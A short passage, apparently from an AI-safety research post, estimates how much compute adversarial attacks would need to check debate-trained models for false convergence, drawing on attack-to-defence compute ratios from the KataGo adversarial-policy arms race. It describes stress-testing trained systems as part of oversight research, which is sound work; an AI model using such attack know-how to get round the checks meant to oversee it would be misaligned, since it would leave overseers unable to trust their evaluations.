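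Checking for false convergence may also take more compute as the target improves. If debate training had the same 18-to-1 ratio of attack to defence compute as the KataGo arms race, a $250 run would need about $4,500 of attacks, though nobody has measured the ratio for language models. Attacks take more compute when the target thinks for longer, because it has to think in every training game. One new attacker in Go needed slightly more than four times the compute to reach targets that searched four times as many positions.
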